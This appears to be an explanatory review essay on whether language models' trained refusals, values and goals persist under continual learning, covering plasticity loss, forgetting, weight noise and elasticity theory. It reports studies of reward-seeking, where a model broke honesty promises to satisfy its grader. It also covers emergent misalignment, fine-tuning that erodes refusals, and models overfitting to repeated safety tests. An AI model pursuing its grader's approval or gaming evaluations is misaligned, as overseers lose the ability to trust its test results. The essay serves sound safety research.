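# Stability of values and goals in continually learning models: loss of plasticity, weight perturbation and resets

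## What it means for a model to keep learning and keep its values

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually stop adjusting the weights before releasing the model, but in a continually learning model the weights keep changing as new data arrives. Developers have also trained the model to be honest, to refuse certain requests, and perhaps to pursue some stated aim, and these dispositions are stored in the same weights. Whether they survive further training is an open question.

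Long training can also make a network bad at learning. Some remedies add random noise to the weights or reset some of them to random starting values. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) concluded that ordinary training is not enough and that sustained learning needs a random component. They worked with image classifiers and a simulated ant, neither of which is trained to refuse requests. In a language model, the noise would also change the weights that refusals depend on.

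### How a model comes to refuse things

The network is first pretrained to predict each next token (a word or part of one) in trillions of tokens of text. After each prediction, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and training adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe this process as assigning blame. The resulting model can continue text but has no settled habit of refusing a request for bomb-making instructions.

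Post-training supplies the habit, typically in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable. In preference optimisation they use pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, set out a common version, in which a separate reward model r learns to score responses from those human judgements. The language model then trains to minimise

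−E[r(x, y)] + β · D_KL(π_θ(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x))

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy that π_θ should stay close to. The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the reference model's. β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty compares outputs only on the prompts used in training. Because it doesn't measure values directly, it protects them only to the extent that they show up in those outputs.

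In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the AI company Anthropic writes that it aimed for behaviour in line with a document it calls Claude's constitution. Anthropic's alignment blog gives some idea of the post-training material. Training on a small set of chats in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma cut misbehaviour to zero in a test where the model itself faced dilemmas while operating software tools, even though the chats contained no tool use. Training on machine-written documents about the constitution, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, also improved alignment, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning (training by reward). This is direct evidence of an alignment gain lasting through further training, though only across the stages of one developer's post-training.

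### The freeze at release, and learning without it

Developers normally stop updating a large language model's weights before release. Dohare and colleagues explain that this is because, if developers just continue training when new data arrives, the new data tends to have too large or too small an effect relative to the old. Developers have usually discarded the network and trained another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

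Safety testing relies on a model's weights staying fixed after training. Unless otherwise noted, the results in Anthropic's system card come from tests on the final snapshot, the weights at the end of training. Chan points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that such results may not hold once the model starts changing, and that current tests are too expensive to run continually.

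Continual learning is training on a sequence of tasks or a changing stream of data, with no final frozen version of the model. Updates may change every weight or use a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which keeps an original weight matrix W fixed and adds to it the product of two thin trained matrices, B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-8 adapter trains only 65,536. Chan lists LoRA among the reasons forgetting is less of a problem than it was, but considers it an incomplete solution because such adapters mostly handle a single step and don't accumulate. Developers can remove an adapter to restore the old model, but while it is in place, the small correction it makes can change which requests the model refuses.

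A model can also learn without any change to its weights, by using examples and instructions in its context (the text available to it during a session) or by writing notes to a file and reading them later. When Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a persistent set of files while it played the card game Slay the Spire, its play improved by three times as much as an earlier model's had with the same help. *Panini* (2026) describes learning from context as a form of continual learning that involves no parameters. Whether learning changes the weights matters here because noise and resets act on weights, and a text file cannot lose the ability to take in new text. Stored text can still change how a model behaves, but as *Panini* notes, someone can check, correct or delete a single record, while weights offer no built-in way to trace a fact to its source or remove it.

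*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay in a series on continually learning agents, distinguishes between bounded and unbounded updates. Unbounded updates can move the system arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested before release. The essay treats updates that are both unbounded and unreadable as by far the most dangerous, and weight updates are the most likely to be both. It also suggests thinking of learning on the job as another phase of post-training with a different objective, which is to do well at whatever job the model has. The data for that phase comes from the job, and by default nobody selects it with alignment in mind.

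### Vietnamese and French

Plasticity is a network's ability to improve on new data within a fixed training budget. Loss of plasticity is the decline of that ability after long training. Catastrophic forgetting is a different problem, in which a network loses earlier skills or behaviours when it trains on something new.

An experiment with languages makes the difference easy to see. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in rotation, French among them, with five billion tokens of each per turn. After every full cycle they took a copy of the model, trained the copy on five billion tokens of Vietnamese, which the rotation never included, and recorded how fast its errors fell. Their measure is the area under the curve of the copy's prediction error (AUC), so a smaller area means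 faster learning. They then compared each cycle k with the first:

100 × (AUC_k / AUC_1 − 1)

A positive number means the model learns Vietnamese less efficiently than it did after one cycle, and the number eventually trended upward in all their models.

Such a model has lost plasticity if, after many cycles, it learns much less from its Vietnamese tokens than it once did, even when its French is as good as ever. Forgetting is a different problem, in which the model may still learn Vietnamese as quickly as ever but afterwards makes mistakes in French that it didn't make before. A network can have both problems at once. The Vietnamese probe detects only loss of plasticity, because the researchers discard the copy's updates before the main training resumes, so what the copy learns can't damage the main model's French.

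Like the French, a trained refusal is something the model learned earlier and that later training may not exercise. Forgetting is therefore an obvious threat, and experiments with successive fine-tuning do find that refusals erode. How plasticity affects refusals is much less clear. The definitions don't imply that a network that has lost plasticity will keep its old values. Its weights still move with each training step, so it could plausibly lose old behaviour while learning little that is new. It would also be harder to correct if its values were bad. Both points are inferences, because the Vietnamese experiment measured learning in models that had no trained refusals.

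### Behaviour, value, goal

An alignment property is any trained disposition that developers want to last, such as refusing harmful requests, being honest, or pursuing a stated goal. These properties need different measurements, and much confusion comes from using the easiest measurement in place of the others.

Refusal is relatively easy to measure because it is a behaviour. Researchers send the model harmful requests, often with some trick meant to get round its training, and calculate the attack success rate (ASR), the share of these requests that the model fulfils. A lower ASR is safer, but a model that refused everything would score zero, so it helps to know the over-refusal rate as well, which is the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if its opening has a similarity above 0.6 to an entry in a dictionary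 of stock refusals. On 913 harmless prompts, the over-refusal rate was 1.33% for a base version of the model Mistral-7B and 1.86% for SafeMoE-XL, a safety-oriented system.

To measure attack success rate (ASR), a person or an automated evaluator has to judge whether each response fulfils the request. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automated evaluators to identical responses from two Llama models under one attack. The resulting rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Two of the evaluators disagreed about which model was weaker. An apparent rise of a few percentage points between two versions of a model therefore means little if the evaluator also changed.

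Keeping the same evaluator doesn't fully solve this. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 responses from the newer Llama model that the human annotator had not counted, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. An update that only changed the wording of a model's refusals could shift such a score. Another popular method searches for refusal phrases and counts every other response as a success. In experiments with weight noise, this method would rate a model as fully compliant if the noise damaged it so badly that it produced only gibberish.

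Values are harder, because a value is a preference that shows across many situations. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, want Claude's character and values to stay the same whether it is helping with fiction, philosophy or a technical problem. They mostly prefer cultivating values to imposing rules, partly because they believe that training even a narrow behaviour has broad effects. For example, a model that learns always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this doesn't help the person, might generalise to caring more about covering itself than about the person. If they are right, an update aimed at one behaviour could unintentionally change a value, and a test of that behaviour alone would not detect the change.

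Bhatia and colleagues measure a model's values by asking it questions that call for a judgement, such as whether a country should stop immigration. They used 550 questions on 11 topics and drew five answers to each. Another model, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. A model's value on a topic is the set of these three probabilities, each averaged over all the questions and answers on that topic. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own on 92% of a sample of 100 answers. This is a decent measure of the positions a model expresses on public controversies, but it probably would not detect a change in honesty, for example, because none of the questions gives the model a reason to lie.

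A model's goal is what its behaviour is aimed at, and researchers have to infer it. The standard example is a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. The two goals produce the same play when the coin is at the right-hand end, so researchers have to move the coin to tell them apart.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model has come to aim at pleasing its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, instead of doing what its developers intend. The researchers took a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies. They trained the first on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the second on documents saying the reverse.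 Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. If the model had followed its developers' wishes, the second copy would have broken the promise more often than the first. If it had a fixed commitment to honesty, the two rates would have been nearly the same.

A stable refusal rate does not prove that a model's goal is stable. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests at release and 98% after a year of updates. It might have refused at release to avoid harm, and a year later because graders reward refusals. Ordinary tests would not show the change, because both goals lead to the same answer wherever the grader wants what the developers want. They lead to different answers where the grader is absent or mistaken. Højmark and colleagues add that the goal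 can depend on context, so the same model might aim to satisfy users in ordinary chat and its grader in tasks that resemble its training. Nor does a falling refusal rate prove that the goal has changed, since the model may only have lost a habit while still pursuing the same goal.

### Persistence, drift and collapse over successive updates

To test whether an alignment property lasts, one can plot a measure of it against the number of updates. The property persists if the curve stays level within measurement error. Drift is a gradual change over successive updates, and collapse is an abrupt loss.

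Bhatia and colleagues use two numbers to help describe such a curve. Drift magnitude is the probability of a given stance at the end of a training phase minus its probability at the start. Drift time is the fraction of the phase that passes before the probability gets close to its highest or lowest point. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. They call any such shift drift, but in the terms above, a change of that size within the first tenth of training looks more like a jump. It was not a collapse, because the model was getting its first round of post-training and had no trained stance to lose.

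Testing a model only before and after a hundred updates shows how much it changed, but not whether it drifted gradually or collapsed suddenly. An average can also hide changes. The attack success rate (ASR) may stay at 5%, for example, while the requests that get through change completely. More frequent testing would help with both problems, but Chan warns that a continually learning model may overfit to tests that developers run repeatedly, especially if the results feed back into its training. Its test results could then stay level while its behaviour elsewhere changed.

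## Experiments on how networks lose the ability to learn

Researchers also used plots of a score against the number of updates to discover that networks become worse at learning. Psychologists saw signs of this in small networks around 2000. Dohare and colleagues gave the most thorough demonstration in modern networks by training image classifiers on thousands of tasks in a row.

### Thousands of small tasks

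Their main test, Continual ImageNet, draws on a database of photographs with 1,000 classes and 700 images per class. Each task is to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. The network makes 250 passes through 1,200 training images, is then tested on 200 new ones, and moves on to another pair. The researchers cleared the final layer between tasks and kept all the other weights. Since they paired the classes at random, the tasks didn't get harder over time, and since each test covered only the current pair, forgetting couldn't lower the score. A falling score therefore meant the network was getting worse at learning.

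*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same work, reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. A linear network achieves about 77%, so by then the hidden layers gave almost no advantage. Changing the step size, which sets how far each update moves the weights, affected when the decline began but didn't prevent it.

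A second test compared an experienced network with a fresh one. The researchers started with five classes of images and added five more at a time, up to 100. They kept the old classes in the training data, again to rule out forgetting. At first, the experienced network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. It fell behind after 40 classes, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

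Dohare and colleagues used MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, to test many conditions with little compute. They made each new task by scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way, and ran up to 800 tasks in sequence. Small networks lost the most plasticity, but even networks with 10,000 units per layer lost some. Changing the task less often didn't prevent the loss either.

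Several standard methods made the loss of plasticity worse. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the loss was catastrophic, and about 60% of the units soon output zero for every image. Normalisation, which keeps the units' outputs in a standard range, helped at first but hurt later. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, did more harm at higher rates. Language models commonly use a version of Adam and some form of normalisation, so these results gave some reason to expect similar problems in them. Penalising large weights helped, as did shrink-and-perturb (scaling all weights towards zero and adding small random noise) and continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few little-used units.

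Networks can lose plasticity even when the task doesn't change. In one experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers also use to align language models with human feedback. On a floor with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing every episode. The ant's changing behaviour altered the data it learned from, so the data was not entirely fixed. The network was also small and controlled only eight joints, so the result may not carry over to language models in post-training.

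### Eight languages in rotation

In 2024 the same researchers considered a systematic study of large language models impossible because of the cost. In June 2026, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues avoided that cost by training eight small models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that converts tokens into numbers. Each cycle through the eight languages runs from English to Russian, and each language's turn of five billion tokens counts as one task. The researchers restarted the optimiser at every task, so the cause of the results has to be in the weights, not in running averages left over from earlier tasks.

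The two smallest models began to learn Vietnamese less efficiently right after the first cycle. The larger ones improved at first, because training on other languages helps a model learn Vietnamese. For the 314-million-parameter model, the area under the error curve shrank by more than 1.5% before it started to grow. The researchers call this turning point the onset of plasticity loss. To locate it more exactly, they ran extra probes after training on Chinese and German, which prepare a model for Vietnamese about as well as Russian does, and smoothed the resulting curve.

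A model learns Vietnamese best at its onset, and this ability can decline slowly afterwards. The 27-million-parameter model reached its onset after 16 tasks, or 80 billion tokens, but it took about 320 billion tokens to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it was after its first cycle.

A power law fits the eight onsets:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

Here P is the number of parameters and T is the number of tasks before the onset. For one billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, so T is about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens at 5 billion tokens per task. For seven billion parameters, T is about 1,800 tasks, or 9 trillion tokens. Seven times the parameters delay the onset only about fivefold, so the researchers doubt that size alone can solve the problem.

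| Parameters | Observed onset (tasks) | Onset from the formula (tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 |
| 1 billion | not tested | 360 |
| 7 billion | not tested | 1,800 |

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the sizes tested. A seven-billion-parameter model is 22 times as large as the largest one in the experiment. The fit also uses only eight points and misses some of them badly, such as the 53-million-parameter model. The exponent has a standard error of about 0.10. Changing it by that much in either direction, while keeping the line through the middle of the data, gives a predicted onset of about 5 to 15 trillion tokens for seven billion parameters. The power law predicted left-out models better than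 the three other curves the researchers tried, but that is weak evidence that it holds for a model 22 times as large.

They also trained the three smallest models on an unchanging mix of all eight languages. All three still lost plasticity, so the loss does not require abrupt changes of language. The rate apparently differed, though. The 27-million-parameter model became worse at learning Vietnamese than it was at its first probe after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion in the rotation. *FIRE* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models pretrained in two phases. The longer the first phase ran past its best point, the worse the model did in the second.

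### Proposed causes

Dohare and colleagues reasoned that only the learner's weights change between the first task and the last, so the initial random weights must have some useful property that training destroys. On MNIST they saw the average weight grow and up to a quarter of the units die, meaning they output zero for every image. A dead unit passes back no gradient, so the weights leading into it stop changing. The effective rank of the layers also fell, which means units were increasingly duplicating each other's work. But dropout made plasticity loss worse without noticeably worsening any of these three measures, so there had to be another cause as well.

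The language models provide more counterexamples. In the 106-million-parameter model, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that the average weight shrank steadily from the eighth cycle to the twentieth, while the model was losing plasticity. In the 53-million-parameter model, the weights grew through the first seven cycles while learning improved. Still, the size of the weights probably matters. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that pulling the weights more strongly towards zero during pretraining led to larger gains from fine-tuning, sometimes even when the base model was worse. This also changed the model's attention matrices and reduced overfitting, so smaller weights may not fully explain the gains.

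Dormant units are a looser category than dead units. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues counted a unit as dormant if its average activity was at most 1% of the average for its layer. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in the eighth layer became dormant. But the 12-million-parameter model, which lost plasticity most severely of the models they examined closely, showed no increase in dormant units after the fifth cycle.

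They also looked at attention heads, the parts of a language model that select which earlier tokens to draw on. A head can collapse onto very few tokens or become so diffuse that it averages over nearly all of them. Collapsed heads became more common over time in the 53-million-parameter model and less common in the 106-million one. Diffuse heads increased before the onset in the 106-million-parameter model, but only after it in the 12-million one, too late to have caused it.

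In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026), Prakash, He and colleagues argue that the other symptoms are different aspects of one underlying change, spectral collapse. Their theory concerns the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error with respect to the weights. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian measures how sharply the error curves in one direction, so an eigenvalue near zero means that the error surface is almost flat in that direction.

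To see why flatness hurts, they analyse a simplified network whose output depends linearly on its trainable weights. The error on a new task splits into components, and after K training steps the share of a component that remains is

(1 − ηλ)^K

where η is the step size and λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix closely related to the Hessian. Suppose η is 0.01 and K is 1,000. With λ = 1, training removes practically all of that component. With λ = 0.01, 90% of it is still there at the end. If most eigenvalues have shrunk towards zero, then most of a new task's error lies in directions where a fixed training budget hardly reduces it.

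On Continual ImageNet, the Hessian had a broad spread of positive eigenvalues at the start of task 50, but by task 300 only a few isolated ones remained clearly above zero. This spectral collapse came before the failures to learn. When Prakash and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the spread wide, the network stayed plastic, and when they removed it, both the spread and the plasticity collapsed. That is better evidence than a correlation, but the penalty also keeps the weights small and the layers' activity diverse, and either effect could explain why the network stayed plastic. The researchers describe their causal claim as empirical and have no results yet for language models. It is therefore unknown whether spectral collapse explains the loss of plasticity in the models where weight growth, dormant units and attention heads all failed to explain it.

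The two groups' results also conflict. Dohare and colleagues found that penalising large weights preserved plasticity on Continual ImageNet, and that continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity when they added image classes step by step. Prakash and colleagues found that each method failed on the benchmark where it had worked for Dohare's group. Differences in tuning might explain the conflict, but it suggests that the causes of plasticity loss are not well understood, even in image classifiers.

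### Overtrained language models

The experiments described so far measure learning but not retention. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took published snapshots from throughout the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned them on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. They tuned the learning rate separately for each snapshot.

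The snapshot at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning but worse afterward. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a reasoning and question-answering benchmark. It performed only as well as a snapshot with half as much pretraining. The researchers saw no such effect in seven-billion-parameter models up to 3 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues regard the decline after fine-tuning as plasticity loss and note that both results fit their power law. The fit is encouraging for one billion parameters, but the seven-billion result is weak evidence for the law because any formula that puts the onset above 3 trillion tokens would fit it equally well.

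To find the reason, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They then added Gaussian noise to the weights and measured how much worse each model became at predicting web text. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern, which they call progressive sensitivity. At first the gains from more pretraining outweigh the extra damage, but past some point the damage grows faster than the gains, and the resulting model gets worse.

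A calculation for a two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. Such a network learns features one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. Learning the nth feature, of size σ_n, reduces the pretraining error by σ_n². But it also gives the noise something more to damage, which adds 2dγ²σ_n to the expected error, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. The net change is therefore

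(2dγ² − σ_n) · σ_n

This is negative while the features are large, so learning them helps. Once σ_n falls below 2dγ², each further feature does more harm than good under noise. With stronger noise, this happens earlier. Real language models are not linear, but the argument makes it less surprising that a better model can also be more fragile.

A smaller learning rate limits the damage, but it can also keep the model from learning the new task well. Even with the best learning rate for each new task, long pretraining eventually made some of the small models worse at learning the task, at retaining their ability to predict web text, or at both. Both got worse after fine-tuning on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems or Python code, only web text prediction got worse, and after fine-tuning on TREC, a question-classification task,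 only performance on the new task did.

Calling all of this plasticity loss may be a mistake. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) interpret overtrained models as learning new things and forgetting old ones more readily, which is nearly the opposite of plasticity loss. They attribute this to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate during pretraining. This leaves the model in a region of high sharpness, where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is large, and fine-tuning then overwrites more of what the model had learned. They also fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at different learning rates. At the same training error, the models fine-tuned at higher learning rates had lost more of their general abilities.

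High sharpness and spectral collapse could in principle occur together, since a network's loss might curve sharply in a few directions and be flat in nearly all the others. Such a network would be easy to damage and slow to train. This is a conjecture, because Rofin and colleagues studied the largest eigenvalue in language models, while Prakash and colleagues studied the full spread of eigenvalues in other networks.

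If refusals in continually learning models are as fragile as other learned behaviour, they would be most at risk in the models that are hardest to retrain. Adding noise to restore plasticity would also be riskier, because the models that most need it would be the least able to tolerate it. These are inferences from tests of general ability.

### Do any of these experiments measure refusals?

None of the studies above measured refusals or values. Springer and colleagues came closest, because their fine-tuning data was partly about harmlessness, but they scored only instruction following and general ability. A few experiments from 2026 are relevant because they train models alternately towards and away from safe behaviour, but none tests whether a long-trained model can still learn something new.

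*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) describes five rounds in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to be unsafe and then to be safe again. Over the rounds, the misaligned model became less unsafe and the realigned model became less safe. A loss of plasticity in the model's safety behaviour could explain this, but so could traces of each kind of training that the other did not fully remove. A test on unfamiliar data could distinguish these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

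Other evidence suggests that earlier training can speed up later learning. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), models that met the same kind of data again after contrary training adapted to it faster the second time, and the effect was stronger when the first exposure had been longer. This held for harmful data and for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. A few steps of malicious fine-tuning brought the misbehaviour back. The result doesn't contradict the Vietnamese experiment, since a model might learn a new rule slowly but still relearn old misbehaviour quickly.

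In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied how plasticity and alignment interact when training alternates between good and bad data, which they wrote nobody had done systematically. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also in the reverse order. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and afterwards it seemed to resist a second misalignment. Then the researchers noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, they could misalign the realigned model again, so the apparent resistance had come from the data. Three phases of about 700 training steps each would also be too short to reveal the kind of plasticity loss seen in the language rotation, which began after more than a million steps in the 314-million-parameter model.

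## Theoretical arguments for and against lasting values

A network that has lost plasticity learns little from new data. One argument for lasting values is that such a network must keep the values it already has, because it would have to learn new ones. If this were right, loss of plasticity would make a model less useful but safer, and restoring plasticity would bring back the risk that its values change.

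The argument treats plasticity and retention as one ability, but a network can be good or bad at either:

| | Good retention | Poor retention |
|---|---|---|
| **High plasticity** | Learns new tasks and goes on refusing. Developers can correct its values. | Learns new tasks and loses its refusals, but retraining can restore them. |
| **Low plasticity** | Learns little and keeps its values, good or bad. Developers struggle to correct them. | Learns little and loses its refusals anyway. Developers struggle to restore them. |

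The tempting argument assumes that no network belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. So far, the whole bottom row rests on reasoning.

### Damage without learning

The argument holds in extreme cases. If every unit in a layer is dead, the weights before it stop moving, and on a flat error surface plain gradient descent takes only tiny steps. But a network can lose plasticity long before its weights stop moving. The optimiser Adam, for example, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a weight with tiny gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients. If those tiny gradients mostly reflect which examples were in the batch, the weight moves without the network learning anything.

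The weights that move may be the ones that refusals depend on. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out, nothing shields safety training from updates that add capabilities. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, estimate the harm (this is a different Springer from the one who studied overtrained models). For a small change Δθ to the weights of an aligned model, the damage to an alignment property is approximately

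½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities on alignment prompts respond to weight changes in each direction. The formula depends only on the size and direction of the weight change, not on the error on the new task, so an update that doesn't improve performance on that task can do as much damage as one that improves it a lot.

The theory assumes that F is large in only a few directions. Suppose that 1,000 directions out of 7 billion are sensitive, all equally so. A random step then does, on average, one seven-millionth of the damage of an equally long step along a sensitive direction. This comparison holds the total length of the step fixed, but engineers usually set the noise per weight. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of n weights has a squared length of about nσ², which cancels the 1/n reduction from spreading the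 step over all directions. The expected damage is then ½σ² times the trace of F (the sum of its sensitivities), so the large number of weights gives no protection.

Training on harmless data is more dangerous than a random step of the same length. Its gradient may have almost no component in the sensitive directions at first, but the gradient changes as the weights cross a curved error surface, and this can bend their path. Under the conditions in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, movement in the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to γt², where t is training time and γ measures how strongly the new task's curvature steers the weights that way. Damage grows with the square of the movement, so it is at least proportional to

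λγ²t⁴

where λ is the smallest curvature among the sensitive directions. Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 16. The result covers only early training, and in its simplest form it assumes that the model starts out perfectly aligned. There is also a way to rescue part of the tempting argument. If loss of plasticity flattens the new task's error surface, γ might shrink too, and refusals would last longer. Whether that happens is unknown.

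Filtering the training data may not stop fine-tuning from weakening a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients, on those with the smallest, and on a random selection all weakened refusals to a comparable degree. This counts against what the paper describes as the usual explanation, that a few harmless-looking examples have gradients that conflict with safety. The paper instead proposes that the model still represents a request as harmful internally, but its late layers stop turning that representation into a refusal.

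Low plasticity also makes a model harder to correct, because the model has to learn the correction. Changing the weights in almost any sensitive direction can damage a refusal, and repairing it requires changing them in the right directions. Restoring an old refusal may still be easier than teaching a new value, since models can relearn old behaviour quickly.

A model can drift from its goals without any weight updates, so drift does not require plasticity in the weights. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues) studies such drift in agents that gradually depart from their assigned objective while working for long periods without supervision.

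### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further training tends to return a model to its pretrained behaviour. They call this elasticity and derive it by treating training as data compression.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. With arithmetic coding, a token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Training the model to assign data a higher probability therefore also shortens the data's code. But the model has a single code for all its data, and the code with the shortest total length favours the most common kinds of data.

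The theorem involves three datasets: D₁ for pretraining, D₂ for alignment and D₃ for further fine-tuning. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the model's normalised compression rates on D₁ and D₂. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and let l be the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. If k is very large and l is very small, then

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

The symbol Θ means that the two sides are proportional up to a constant factor, so each dataset's compression rate changes in inverse proportion to its size. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The alignment data corresponds to the weaker spring, which stretches further under the same force.

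Suppose the pretraining set is 1,000 times the size of the alignment set, and ignore the constant for now. If some fine-tuning lengthens the code for pretraining text by 0.0001 bits per token, a change too small to notice in ordinary text, it lengthens the code for alignment data by 0.1 bits per token. A 20-token refusal then takes two more bits to encode, so it is a quarter as likely as before.

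The constant can make a big difference, though. In the proof, the ratio between the two changes is about k/α², where α describes how evenly probability is spread over possible responses, and the proof assumes that α is large. A thousandfold difference in size gives roughly a hundredfold difference in effect if α = 3, but only a tenfold one if α = 10. The paper also defines the normalised rate as a constant minus the ordinary compression rate, which would make a higher value better, but then interprets a higher value as worse. The proof therefore supports the ratio better than the direction of the change, and experiments have to show that compression of the alignment data gets worse.

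Some of the theorem's assumptions are simplifications, such as that the vocabulary has only two tokens and that larger models capture longer stretches of each response exactly. Ji and colleagues say their main theoretical limitation is the assumption that response probabilities in every dataset follow a Pareto distribution (a heavy-tailed curve) with the same parameters. Two other assumptions seem more serious for continual learning. One is that the model trains on all three datasets together, which makes the order of training irrelevant, even though forgetting depends on order. The other is that the new data is much smaller than the alignment set, a limit that a model could easily exceed after learning from its work for a year.

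Their experiments measured training loss and the safety or tone of responses, not plasticity. In one, they saved three successive snapshots while fine-tuning each of three Llama models on each of three datasets. They then trained earlier snapshots to imitate later ones, and vice versa. Training later snapshots to imitate earlier ones gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes large (0.227 against 0.323) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). Elasticity predicts this result, but the later snapshots had also been trained longer on that kind of data, which could itself lower their loss.

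The other experiment gives stronger evidence for elasticity. The researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe data started out safer but lost their safety faster, and could end up less safe than models that had seen less. The decline then slowed and levelled off. Larger Qwen models declined faster at first than smaller ones, and so did versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. The researchers saw the same pattern when they reversed the order on film reviews, training for negative reviews first and positive ones second. Unsafe data would undo safety training whether or not models are elastic, so the evidence for elasticity is how the speed of the decline varies with the amount of earlier training data, model size and pretraining.

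*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* found that safety-trained models became less safe after fine-tuning on unrelated data from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. Safety declined faster in models whose safety data consisted of near-identical template refusals than in models trained on varied refusals, even when the models were compared at the same level of safety. Elasticity alone doesn't predict this difference, because it concerns the amount of data and not its variety.

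Elasticity also doesn't explain why the models with more initial training relearned faster, even when they all restarted from about their original score. A spring that has returned to its resting length behaves the same no matter how far it was stretched. In the paper's theory, the rate of change also includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of an aligned response. This factor is about 0.01 when p is 99% and 0.25 when p is 50%. A strong tendency to refuse could therefore weaken slowly for a long time and then quickly.

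Elasticity already has practical uses. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), for instance, draws on it to choose training examples.

### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

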